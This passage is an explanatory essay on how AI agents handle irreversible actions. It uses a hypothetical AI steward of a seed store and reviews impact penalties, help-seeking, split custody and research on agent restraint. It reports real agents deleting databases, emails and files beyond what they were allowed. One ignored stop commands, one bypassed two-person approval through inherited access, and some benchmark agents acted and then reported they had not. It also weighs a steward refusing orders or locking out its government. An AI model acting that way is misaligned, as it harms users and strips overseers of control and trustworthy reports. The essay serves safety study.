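This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to supervise everything a superintelligent steward does. Deciding whether to allow one fire is easier, because the inhabitants can understand what would burn and that the decision can wait without following a thousand-year forecast. If they can't follow the steward's argument, they can refuse, and the steward can try again to explain it. Refusing could be a harmful mistake if the danger were real and close, which is a good reason to agree on emergency powers beforehand.

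The steward should also accept a refusal until it has something new to tell the inhabitants. Each new request adds a chance that they will approve the fire by mistake, just as each yearly review adds a chance that the steward will mistakenly favour it.

### If nobody has arrived yet

The steward might be preparing an empty world for settlers and decide to burn the store before their ship arrives. Rost holds that the power to override an artificial authority should rest with identifiable human institutions, and that those institutions must be capable of using it, but an empty world has no such institutions.

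The steward's makers could still correct it from a distance. If the world orbited the nearest star beyond the Sun, a question and its answer would take about eight and a half years. That would be too slow for an emergency but fast enough for a decision about seeds that will keep for decades. The steward could also consult another AI, though one with the same training might share its mistakes.

Rost finds the law of trustees the most promising model for an authority that nobody chose. A trustee must act in the interests of the people it serves, and the arrangement must remain revocable. Some beneficiaries may not have been born yet, and courts in some countries can appoint someone to speak for them. The steward's makers could do the same for the settlers by naming a person at home whose only job is to argue for leaving the store intact. But revoking the steward's authority would not restore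 a store that had burned before the settlers landed.

The steward's argument is also weaker on an empty world. The steward wants to burn the store because somebody might one day release the life inside. If nobody ever arrives, burning the store is pointless unless the steward distrusts itself or the AIs that replace it. If settlers are on their way, it can wait and ask them. Burning the store first makes sense only if the steward expects them to release everything before it can explain the danger, and it would need strong evidence to believe that about people it has never met.

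### When the overseers give the order

Human correction can also fail because the humans themselves want the store destroyed. The inhabitants' government might order the steward to burn it to save money or to spite a rival region. An AI that always deferred to its overseers would then be more dangerous than one that used its own judgment. It would carry out their worst decision faster and more thoroughly than reluctant officials, who might leak the plan or hide a few trays of seeds.

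An AI can accept correction without obeying every order. The four requirements in Soares and colleagues' definition concern whether people can alter the AI or turn it off. A steward could refuse to light the fire, explain why, and still let the government retrain or replace it. The government could still burn the store by other means, but it would need people to do the work, and they would have time to object. If the steward locked the officials out of the vault, it would again be imposing its own judgement on the inhabitants, this time in favour of the seeds.

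Some people would let the steward lock the vault against its government, since a locked vault does less lasting damage than a fire. If locking it was a mistake, a later generation can open it, as long as the steward eventually gives way. But a steward that may overrule its government whenever it is confident enough is hard to correct on other matters, and it may not always choose the cautious option. I think it should refuse the order and make the refusal public, but not fight the people who come to switch it off. This would not save the store from a government determined to burn it. To do that reliably, the steward would need power over the government that nobody could take away, and the inhabitants would then have no protection if the steward later decided to burn the store.

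## Can machines and storage be designed so that no single decision is final?

An AI steward could burn the seed store because a government ordered it to or, if it disobeys when it sees fit, by its own decision. Researchers have looked for safeguards that depend less on who gives the order. Some are built into the AI's objective or training, while others involve the storage building, control of its keys, and duplicate seed collections.

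### Charging an AI for lost options

An impact penalty is a term in an AI's objective that charges it for reducing what can still be reached or achieved. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a robot whose only task is to cross a room quickly. If a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot breaks it, because nobody told it to care about vases. Its designers can't list everything it should leave alone, so they give it the total reward

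*r* − β·*d*

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the robot has moved the world from some baseline, and β sets the price. Designers use a price instead of a ban because some tasks need irreversible acts. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs.

Krakovna and colleagues call their version of *d* relative reachability. In its simplest form, *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *x* to state *s*, and 0 if it can't. Let *b* be the baseline, *x* the state that the agent has brought about and *N* the number of possible states. Then

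*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0)

where the sum runs over every state *s*. This is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach any more.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states, and call their method attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent some extra goals, which can be random. Let *Qᵢ*(*a*) be how well the agent could do on goal *i* after act *a*, and *Qᵢ*(∅) how well it could do after doing nothing. The total reward is

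*r* − λ · Σ|*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(∅)| ÷ Σ*Qᵢ*(∅)

where λ sets the price. Random goals are useful because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint on a factory floor gets in the way of everything that needs a clean floor, which may include the goal that the designers meant to give the agent but got wrong.

A simplified seed store illustrates both penalties. Suppose the steward's world has four states: the store is shut, the store is open for research, the species live in the wild, or the species are gone. The steward can open and shut the store freely. Once the species are released into the wild, nobody can gather them back into the store, though people could exterminate them. In the baseline, the steward does nothing and the store stays shut.

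A random goal gives each state a score between 0 and 1, and an agent that can reach several states will settle in the one with the highest score. The best of four random scores averages 0.8, the best of two averages 0.67, and a single score averages 0.5. With many random goals, the penalty for burning the store is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38, before the designers multiply it by λ.

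| What the steward does | States it can still reach | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Opens the vault | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases the life | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Burns the store | 1 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

Both penalties are highest for the fire and zero for opening the vault, and the formulas didn't need any terms about seeds. But a steward can still choose to burn the store if it values the fire more than the penalty. With β at 1, it would do so if it valued the fire at more than 0.75, and a steward that expected to spare billions of animals might value it at millions. The designers could raise the penalty, but one high enough to stop such a steward might also stop it from doing its ordinary work.

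The penalties also depend on how the designers divide the world into states. If they counted 97 kinds of research as separate states, there would be 100 states in all. The penalties for burning the store and releasing the life would then be nearly equal, at 0.99 and 0.98. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people.

### From toy worlds to language models

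The early tests used gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In one, an agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with no penalty took that route, while agents with either of the two penalties took a slightly longer one and left the box where it could still be moved. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed. Neither route allowed an exact return, so the agent received the maximum penalty either way, just as it would receive the same penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred.

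Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds in 2019. The full version passed all five tests, while an ordinary agent failed three. In the box world, five random goals were enough. These results showed that the idea could work, but relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states would require a trillion comparisons.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tested the penalty using a single random goal in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the penalised agent earned 111 per cent of the ordinary agent's reward and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. In another task, the penalty prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and in a third the agent did worse at its job. When the researchers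 raised the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving. They also warn that an agent can still make damaging mistakes while it is learning, and the steward has only one store to learn on.

Language models now do office work through software tools, and side effects are still common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of runs by 11 leading models. Nobody can calculate every state such an agent could reach, so Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from other models. The method penalises an action according to how far its scores differ from those of a safe fallback action. The penalty's weight rises after each harmful action and falls a little after each harmless one, so the rate of harm settles near a target the user has chosen.

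They tried this on a text adventure game in which players can lie, steal and hurt people for gain. With no penalty, the agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. A target of 15 per cent lowered the rate to 12.7 per cent and left the agent's game score about the same. A target of 5 per cent lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent, but the average score fell from 54 to 39.5. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a milder trade-off for AI agents that do one another favours, some of which the researchers had set up as traps. A penalty for harming absent teams cut the harm rate among the trap favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, and the share of favours granted fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

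Overman and Bayati say that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If a steward made a thousand decisions and one of them was to burn the store, its rate of harm would be 0.1 per cent, well within any target they tried. The price would go up after the burning, too late to protect the store.

### The choice of baseline

An impact penalty compares the world with a baseline, and a badly chosen baseline can make the agent behave strangely. The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt. A steward built the same way would have a reason to prevent other people's irreversible acts as well as its own. It might stop the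 inhabitants from releasing the stored life even if they had studied the question for a century and voted unanimously to do it.

Designers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent then has no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counted as a difference. The agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. A steward might likewise rescue a tray of seeds from a failing freezer and then put it back, where the seeds would thaw.

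A third option is to compare each act with doing nothing at that step, looking ahead to catch delayed effects. This avoided both problems in the tests, but it fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an AI driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the AI receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

Like the driver, the steward can't safely do nothing, because it runs the freezers. If it stopped acting, the seeds would thaw and die, so a comparison of outcomes far enough in the future would make burning the store seem little worse than inaction. The designers could define the baseline as keeping the freezers running and changing nothing else, but then they would have to know in advance what needed protecting, which impact penalties were meant to make unnecessary.

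Designers also have to decide whether to penalize gains. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility preservation penalizes any change. Turner and colleagues chose to penalize both because an agent about to be shut down gains options by disabling its off switch, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. In their test, the version that penalized only losses disabled the switch, and the version that penalized any change did not. But the agent is then penalized for improvements too. If the steward built a second seed store, it could incur a penalty because many goals would become easier to achieve.

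Both penalties measure what the agent itself can reach or achieve. A steward could permanently lock the inhabitants out of the vault and incur very little penalty, because it could still open the door.

### Asking before a step with no return

An AI that is penalized for irreversible acts still decides for itself whether an act is worth the penalty. It could instead ask someone first, but asking about everything would make it useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, work out when an agent should ask.

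Most learning algorithms try every kind of behaviour and learn from the results. Plaut and colleagues show why this can't work when errors are permanent. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, one of which leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo that choice. Some earlier theories avoided this problem by judging an agent only on how well it did from the state it had reached. By that standard, an AI that destroyed a seed store would be judged faultless if it then managed what was left as well as possible.

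Their own solution gives the agent a mentor and rests on these assumptions:

- The agent can ask at any step, and the mentor shows what they would do before the agent acts.
- The agent can measure how similar its situation is to earlier ones.
- What it has learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as they become less alike.
- Some standard conditions from learning theory hold.

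The agent needs no knowledge of its world at the start, and it may never see the same situation twice. It mostly follows an ordinary learning method and asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

The agent's regret is the total reward that the mentor would expect from the same starting point, minus the agent's own. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Their averages per step therefore fall towards zero, so the agent ends up doing nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

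This guarantee is stronger than a low rate of harm. Suppose the steward burned the store on the first day, and the loss added 1 unit of regret at every later step. The total regret would be about *T*, which the theorem does not allow, so the chance of such an early fire must shrink towards zero as *T* grows. Under Overman and Bayati's method, the same fire would count as a single bad step.

However, the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. The bound on regret grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the bound per step after a million steps is about 0.03 if *n* is 1, but about 0.53 if *n* is 10. Describing a whole world would take far more than ten dimensions. The proof that the agent will eventually need to ask few questions also doesn't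 show that this will happen soon.

The steward has never burned a world's only seed store, so it should find the situation unfamiliar and ask. Whether it does depends on how it measures similarity. If it has burned thousands of trays of dead seed with the mentor's approval, and it treats living seed as similar, it may go ahead without asking. The steward also learns to do only about as well as its mentor, so a mentor who would burn the store offers no protection. The inhabitants may not want the steward to start using the furnace on its own. They could require it to ask before every use, however familiar the task had become.

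### Stopping when unsure

Sometimes nobody is available to answer. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models would be safer if they could quit. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The users meant no harm, but their instructions left out important details.

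When the researchers told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness fell by 0.03, as scored by another AI model. Telling the models only that they were free to quit raised safety by 0.17. The models responded very differently. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while the smallest Llama model never quit.

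The loss of usefulness looks tiny partly because the tasks were so vague that models that carried on often did badly anyway, with helpfulness scores of around 1 out of 3. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also included 24 tasks in which the user had supplied everything the agent needed, including permission. GPT-4o completed 19 of these with no special instructions, but only 1 when instructed to be cautious. Three of the seven models they tested completed more of these tasks when given the same instruction, so its effect on usefulness varies a great deal between models.

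Moving the caution out of the model gave better results. A separate program sits between the model and its tools and blocks an action if a required detail is missing, if the program can't confirm the state of the system, or if a second model finds that the user has not approved that particular act. The agent then asks for what is missing, makes one limited check, or hands the decision to a person. With this program in place, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 authorised tasks. Across all seven models, the method stopped 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and let through 75 to 92 per cent of authorised ones. Missing about one hazardous action in ten may be tolerable when the worst result is a wrong bonus payment, but not when the action could burn down the seed store.

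Quitting also depends on a model acting on its uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose, even when their stated confidence implied they should abstain. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained models learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant.

A steward that is confident in its decision will not quit, however good it is at detecting its own doubt. A permission check is more useful in this case because it doesn't depend on the steward's confidence. Quitting can also be dangerous, since the seeds might be lost if the steward stopped out of caution halfway through repairing the freezers.

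### Copies and keys

Zhai and colleagues recommend designing tools so that actions are reversible by default, or ordering the work so that irreversible steps come last. The people who build a seed store have similar choices.

Storage can be designed with independent copies, so that one mistaken decision does not destroy them all. In 1998 a mistaken command deleted most of the files for the film *Toy Story 2*, and the studio's backups did not work. The film survived because one of its makers had a copy on a computer at home, where the command could not reach it. If three sites each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their samples of a species in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three sets that year is one in a million. But if one AI runs all three sites and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to destroy the samples, the chance of losing everything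 is still 1 per cent.

Copies also make a reckless release more likely, because each custodian who holds a full set could release it alone. Split custody can reduce this risk by requiring several people to act together. In the earlier example of twenty officials who could each burn the store alone, the chance of a mistaken fire was 64 per cent. If burning it required two officials to turn their keys, the chance would be about 26 per cent, falling to about 8 per cent with three and 0.3 per cent with five. These figures assume that the officials judge independently, so giving the keys to copies of one AI would reduce the risk much less.

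In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret into, say, five parts so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. The inhabitants could encrypt the genome files and divide the key this way among five custodians. The files would remain readable if two custodians lost their parts, and two rogue custodians could not read them. Living seeds can't be divided this way, but a vault that stores them can have several locks.

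Locks might not stop a steward that ran the whole world. It could copy the keys, imitate the keyholders' voices or send a machine to cut through the wall. It could also ruin the seeds without entering the store, by switching off the cooling. Split custody would therefore have to cover the power supply as well as the vault, and the people sharing custody would need a way to keep the freezers running without the steward.

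### Delay and quarantine

Some bank vaults have time locks, which even the manager can't open before a set hour, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. The inhabitants could similarly require ninety days' public notice before anyone burned the store. The delay would give reviewers time and guard against a brief malfunction or a ruler's bad temper. The rule would need an exception for emergencies such as the leaking tray of virus, but a steward could try to pass off an ordinary fire as an emergency.

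A waiting period is little use against a steward that runs everything. If the steward controls the news, the notice may reach nobody. If it controls the clock, it can make the ninety days pass in an afternoon. If it controls the police and the power stations, the inhabitants may object for the full ninety days and still be unable to prevent the fire.

Quarantine means putting something out of use instead of destroying it. Most computers do this with deleted files, which stay in a bin until someone empties it. A steward that feared a reckless release of the samples could seal the vault behind several metres of concrete. This would remove much of the danger it feared, and later decision-makers could dig the samples out if the steward turned out to be wrong.

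Quarantine works less well when the stored thing is dangerous, since a sealed freezer of smallpox virus can still leak. It also works less well for living things than for files, because seeds would slowly die if nobody could get in to tend them. And while the steward ran the whole world, it could end the quarantine at any time.

Each of these safeguards needs a person or machine that the steward does not control. The inhabitants could arrange this by never putting the furnace, the freezers, the clock and the keys under one AI, though separate systems would cost more and might sometimes disagree. If they have already handed everything over, the only safe copy is one that the steward can't reach, such as samples on a ship that left years ago. But sending that ship would also have been irreversible, because nobody could call it back and whoever received the samples could release the life in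 them without asking anyone.

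## What do present AI agents do when an action cannot be undone?

Many people now let AI agents delete files, email and databases for them, though nobody has put one in charge of a world's only seed store. Some agents have destroyed things their users wanted to keep. Reports of these cases usually begin with a user's own post online, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it does.

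### Four deletions in 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test system when it hit a credential mismatch. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live customer database along with the volume's backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

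Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the project's rules forbade deletion without permission. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. Railway's system did not require confirmation. Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, which is three lines long and identifies the volume only by a code, so a reader could not have told from it that the data was live.

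*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". The agent produced this explanation after the event, in answer to an angry question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

At first the loss looked permanent. PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup, and people began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway recovered the data two days later, apparently in full. Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster. Its website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions made through the interface that programs use took effect immediately. Railway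 has since added the same delay to that interface.

Another Railway customer, who had accidentally deleted the contents of a database, asked for the same help in a support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply explained that the two cases were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot in case that happens. The larger deletion was therefore easier to undo, and neither customer seems to have known beforehand what Railway could recover. An agent that sorts its actions into reversible and irreversible ones may also have no way of knowing what can be recovered.

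In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, gave an agent built on the OpenClaw software access to her Gmail account. She had first tried it on a small practice inbox, where it worked as she intended, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. In her real inbox, it began deleting email in bulk. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that she repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

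Yue had given the agent access to the inbox, but withdrawing her permission while it was working had no effect. Neither report mentions a surviving copy of the emails. The story is based on her own account. Her practice run did not show what the agent would do with a full inbox, which is a limit of small trials.

The largest loss rests on still thinner evidence, a Reddit post that has since disappeared. In September a software developer reported that he had given the coding agent Claude Code 11 repair jobs and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten jobs went well. The last involved clearing out an old test folder that contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to files stored elsewhere, in this case the developer's live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. The agent was supposed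 to delete about 7,300 of those, and the other 48,218 were live.

The developer kept a version history of his work with a program called Git, but it was stored on the same computer, and the cleanup destroyed it too. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the files' contents. TechRadar mentions no copy elsewhere and does not report whether he recovered anything with the file-recovery software that other Reddit users suggested.

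William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and a set of class notes from 2023, and had not yet updated the page numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire*, which relies on Baude's own account, reports that he later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

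Baude and the developer had each given an agent a limited job on files they cared about. Neither had authorised the deletion, and both agents reported it promptly. The developer's loss was worse because the project history was within reach of the same cleanup, not because the loss was much larger. Baude's files survived in a place the agent's error did not reach. Aleppo and Wad Medani differed in the same way.

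### Incidents on the public record

Wang and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records, and kept 695 cases in which something went wrong between a working AI agent and the people who used or encountered it. In 453 cases the user took part at every step, and in 242 the agent did more of the work on its own. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and an incident could count under several.

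In 42 incidents, or 6 per cent, the people affected could not effectively repair the result. Twenty-two of these came from the group with closer human involvement, where the problem was usually a false statement that kept reappearing rather than a deletion. Microsoft's Copilot, for instance, falsely said that a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on, and the claim returned three days after it was corrected.

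The other 20 came from agents working more independently, where people more often needed to undo an action. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing temporary files from one project when it deleted a whole section of the user's drive, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent was testing what it could do in a booking system and removed a stranger from a waiting list. The user asked it to reverse this, but it could not restore the stranger's place. That person had never dealt with the agent or agreed to anything, much like the inhabitants in the seed-store case.

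Wang and colleagues also count 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent was working more independently. Instructions given in advance may not help either. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database after he had told it to change nothing.

Amazon's Kiro agent got past a stronger safeguard, a requirement that two people approve changes to Amazon's live systems. In December 2025 an engineer assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's high level of access, which let it skip that approval. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. A steward could get past split custody of a seed store in the same way, if it inherited access that let it skip the required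 approvals.

The researchers warn that their counts show what people have reported, not how common each failure is. Someone who quickly restores a lost file has little reason to report it. The collection is also incomplete. The researchers checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing categories.

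### Whether agents take more care before a final step

Controlled tests, unlike incident reports, can measure how often an agent does the right thing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of simulated office tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should go ahead. The other version has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail or two contradictory records. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores 0 per cent, and random guessing scores at most 25 per cent.

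The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 per cent, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and held back from 59.1 per cent of those they should not have done. These scores are from the first half of 2026, and developers have released newer models since.

In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for rebooking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those in which the agent should have held back, it went ahead and then reported that it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In the tasks where the warning sign appeared partway through, 74 per cent of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the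 agent.

Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email, with tasks that only produce a report. Models held back at nearly the same rate in both, though one would hope for more caution with changes. They held back in 58.5 per cent of the cases where they should not have made the change, and in 61.8 per cent of the cases where they should not have produced the report. This is not quite a test of irreversibility, because many changes are easy to reverse.

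*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) describes 156 short invented scenarios in which a model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Twelve pairs of scenarios differ in whether the action can be undone. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent is about to delete a small image. One version sends the image to a bin that keeps it for 30 days, and the other deletes it permanently.

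All ten models were less willing to act when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. So present models respond to irreversibility, at least when someone describes the action and asks for a verdict. These figures are rough, because about half of the pairs that varied either reversibility or the stakes also changed something else.

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out themselves with simulated tools, instead of judging an action shown to them. Every model stopped to ask less often than it had said it should. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask permission in 47.5 per cent of its verdicts, but it ended only 4.2 per cent of its tasks with a question. The two tests differed in several ways, and the study doesn't show which difference caused the drop. For example, the verdict test listed "ask" as one of four options,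 which may have reminded the model that it could ask.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause inside three smaller models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. These models sometimes judged correctly that a rule forbade an action and still preferred that action to the alternatives. The researchers could still detect this information inside the model at the moment of choice, so it had not been lost. When they altered the model's internal activity to push its verdict strongly towards "block", its choice of action shifted less than 11 per cent as much as when they pushed on that choice directly. Improving these models' verdicts would therefore do little to improve their conduct. The researchers measured which action each model preferred from a fixed list, so the result may not apply to larger models doing long jobs.

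Clear rules help a great deal. Pochampally gave three models written policies that determined whether to act or ask, and the models applied them correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. But a written rule did not stop the PocketOS agent. The test cases were short and focused on the rule, whereas a working agent may meet an obstacle hours into a job, with the rule far back in its instructions.

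### Going beyond what the user allowed

An agent can exceed its authority without doing damage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give the example of a user who asks which emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted some. The deleted emails were only advertisements, but she had asked for advice. This is a very small example of the inhabitants' second complaint against the steward, that it never asked them.

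Zhang and colleagues collected 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped and built 286 simulated tasks from them. Each task specifies what the user asked for and which actions would go beyond it. The simulation doesn't block those actions, but the agent can always finish the job without them. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who approves proposals within the task and refuses the rest. The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

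Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6 per cent for the worst. In one run, the user wanted help with a programming error and had allowed the agent to consult a forum. The agent posted some of the user's sensitive code there and then reported the correct fix. Deleting such a post doesn't undo the disclosure to people who have already read it.

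The researchers also compared runs under different conditions.

| Comparison | Overstepped in the first case | Overstepped in the second | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% | 19.1% | No |
| Overstepping would or would not cause direct harm | 17.9% | 20.8% | No |
| Ordinary pressure or planted malicious instructions | 23.5% | 17.6% | Yes |
| Agent did or did not ask the user before finishing | 14.0% | 21.6% | Yes |

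In the third comparison, agents behaved worse under everyday pressures than when somebody had planted instructions to mislead them. This may be because developers train models to resist such attacks, while an ordinary obstacle looks like part of the job.

The last comparison fits the theory that asking helps but doesn't prove it, because agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software, the reasoning effort and the type of work. Agents that had asked a question still overstepped in about one run in seven.

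The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the overall figure of 19.2 per cent does not show how often agents exceed their authority in everyday jobs. But they counted only the forms of overstepping that they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others. Each run was limited to five minutes, and no task tested whether an agent would stay within its authority for months.

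### What developers tell their models to do

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to take special care before potentially destructive actions. The constitution's reasoning is close to the case for asking first in the off-switch game. Mistakes can spread further when an AI works on its own, and pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step. For other decisions, Anthropic encourages Claude to keep working, for example by making choices that people can easily reverse later.

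The constitution also allows Claude to raise concerns, propose an alternative, ask for further authority or decline to take part when it disagrees with the people it works for. But Claude should avoid drastic action on its own judgement. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude often sees only part of a situation, can't always check what it has been told or consult a colleague, and may be the target of deliberate deception. Its copies may also all repeat the same error.

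These reasons would weaken as the AI learned more, and a steward might reply that none of them applies to it. But the constitution also contains a reason that does not depend on Claude being wrong. Even if Claude concluded correctly that defying its overseers would be good, people would not have its evidence, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI they can rightly trust on the evidence they do have. This reason applies to a steward however wise it is, though it would also require an AI to hold back in the rare case where acting alone would be best.

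In September 2025, OpenAI added guidance for agents to the Model Spec, its published rules for its models. Under this guidance, an agent should work within a scope agreed with the user, limit side effects, and report them. When instructions are unclear and the model is acting in the outside world, it should lean towards caution and limit the irreversible harm a wrong assumption could cause. The Model Spec also forbids a model to adopt goals beyond its instructions, including enforcing morality, which would rule out a steward burning the store to spare future animals.

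Both documents describe the developers' aims. Claude models were involved in at least three of the four deletions described above, which shows that writing a rule doesn't guarantee a model will follow it, even when the user has added a rule of their own. These cases don't show that Claude deletes files more often than its rivals, because many programmers use it and the reports don't count the jobs that went well.

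### From lost files to a seed store

The agents in these reports deleted things during small jobs, usually because they misread what a command would affect or did not stop to check. None of the reports describes an agent that destroyed something because it judged the world would be better off without it. The steward has thought for a long time and knows exactly what would burn, so a rate of 19.2 per cent in five-minute office tasks cannot be used to estimate how likely a steward would be to decide to start the fire.

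A perfect score on these tests would not be very reassuring either. An agent that asks whether it may delete an image loses nothing important if the user refuses. The steward believes that a refusal could lead to the suffering of billions of animals, so unlike the agents in these tests, it has a reason not to ask. An AI could be careful with other people's files for years without showing how it would act when it cared that much about the answer.

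The evidence applies most directly to the simpler danger that the steward might destroy the store by accident. Suppose the inhabitants ask it to incinerate some trays of dead seed, and an old catalogue entry points from one of those trays to the living collection. A steward that followed the entry without checking would make the same mistake as the agent that followed the junctions. It could do so without any theory about wild animals, so years of debate about its values might not prevent the loss of the species.

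The recoveries at PocketOS and in Chicago, like the genebank rescues, are good evidence that copies protect against carelessness, but they provide little evidence about whether copies would protect against a steward that tried to find and destroy every one.

More capable agents are also not necessarily more restrained. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the combinations of model and software that completed more tasks did not overstep any less, and extra reasoning made no overall difference. Liu and colleagues found that newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. They also found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, so developers can evidently improve restraint.

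Finally, the inhabitants could not rely on what the steward told them it would do. It might sincerely say that it would always ask before burning anything. The models in Pochampally's study often said they would ask when someone showed them a proposed action, but they asked less when they had to do the work themselves. Researchers could discover this because they could run the same task repeatedly with nothing real at stake. The inhabitants could test the steward on small deletions and in simulations, but they could observe its decisions about the real store only until one wrong decision destroyed it.
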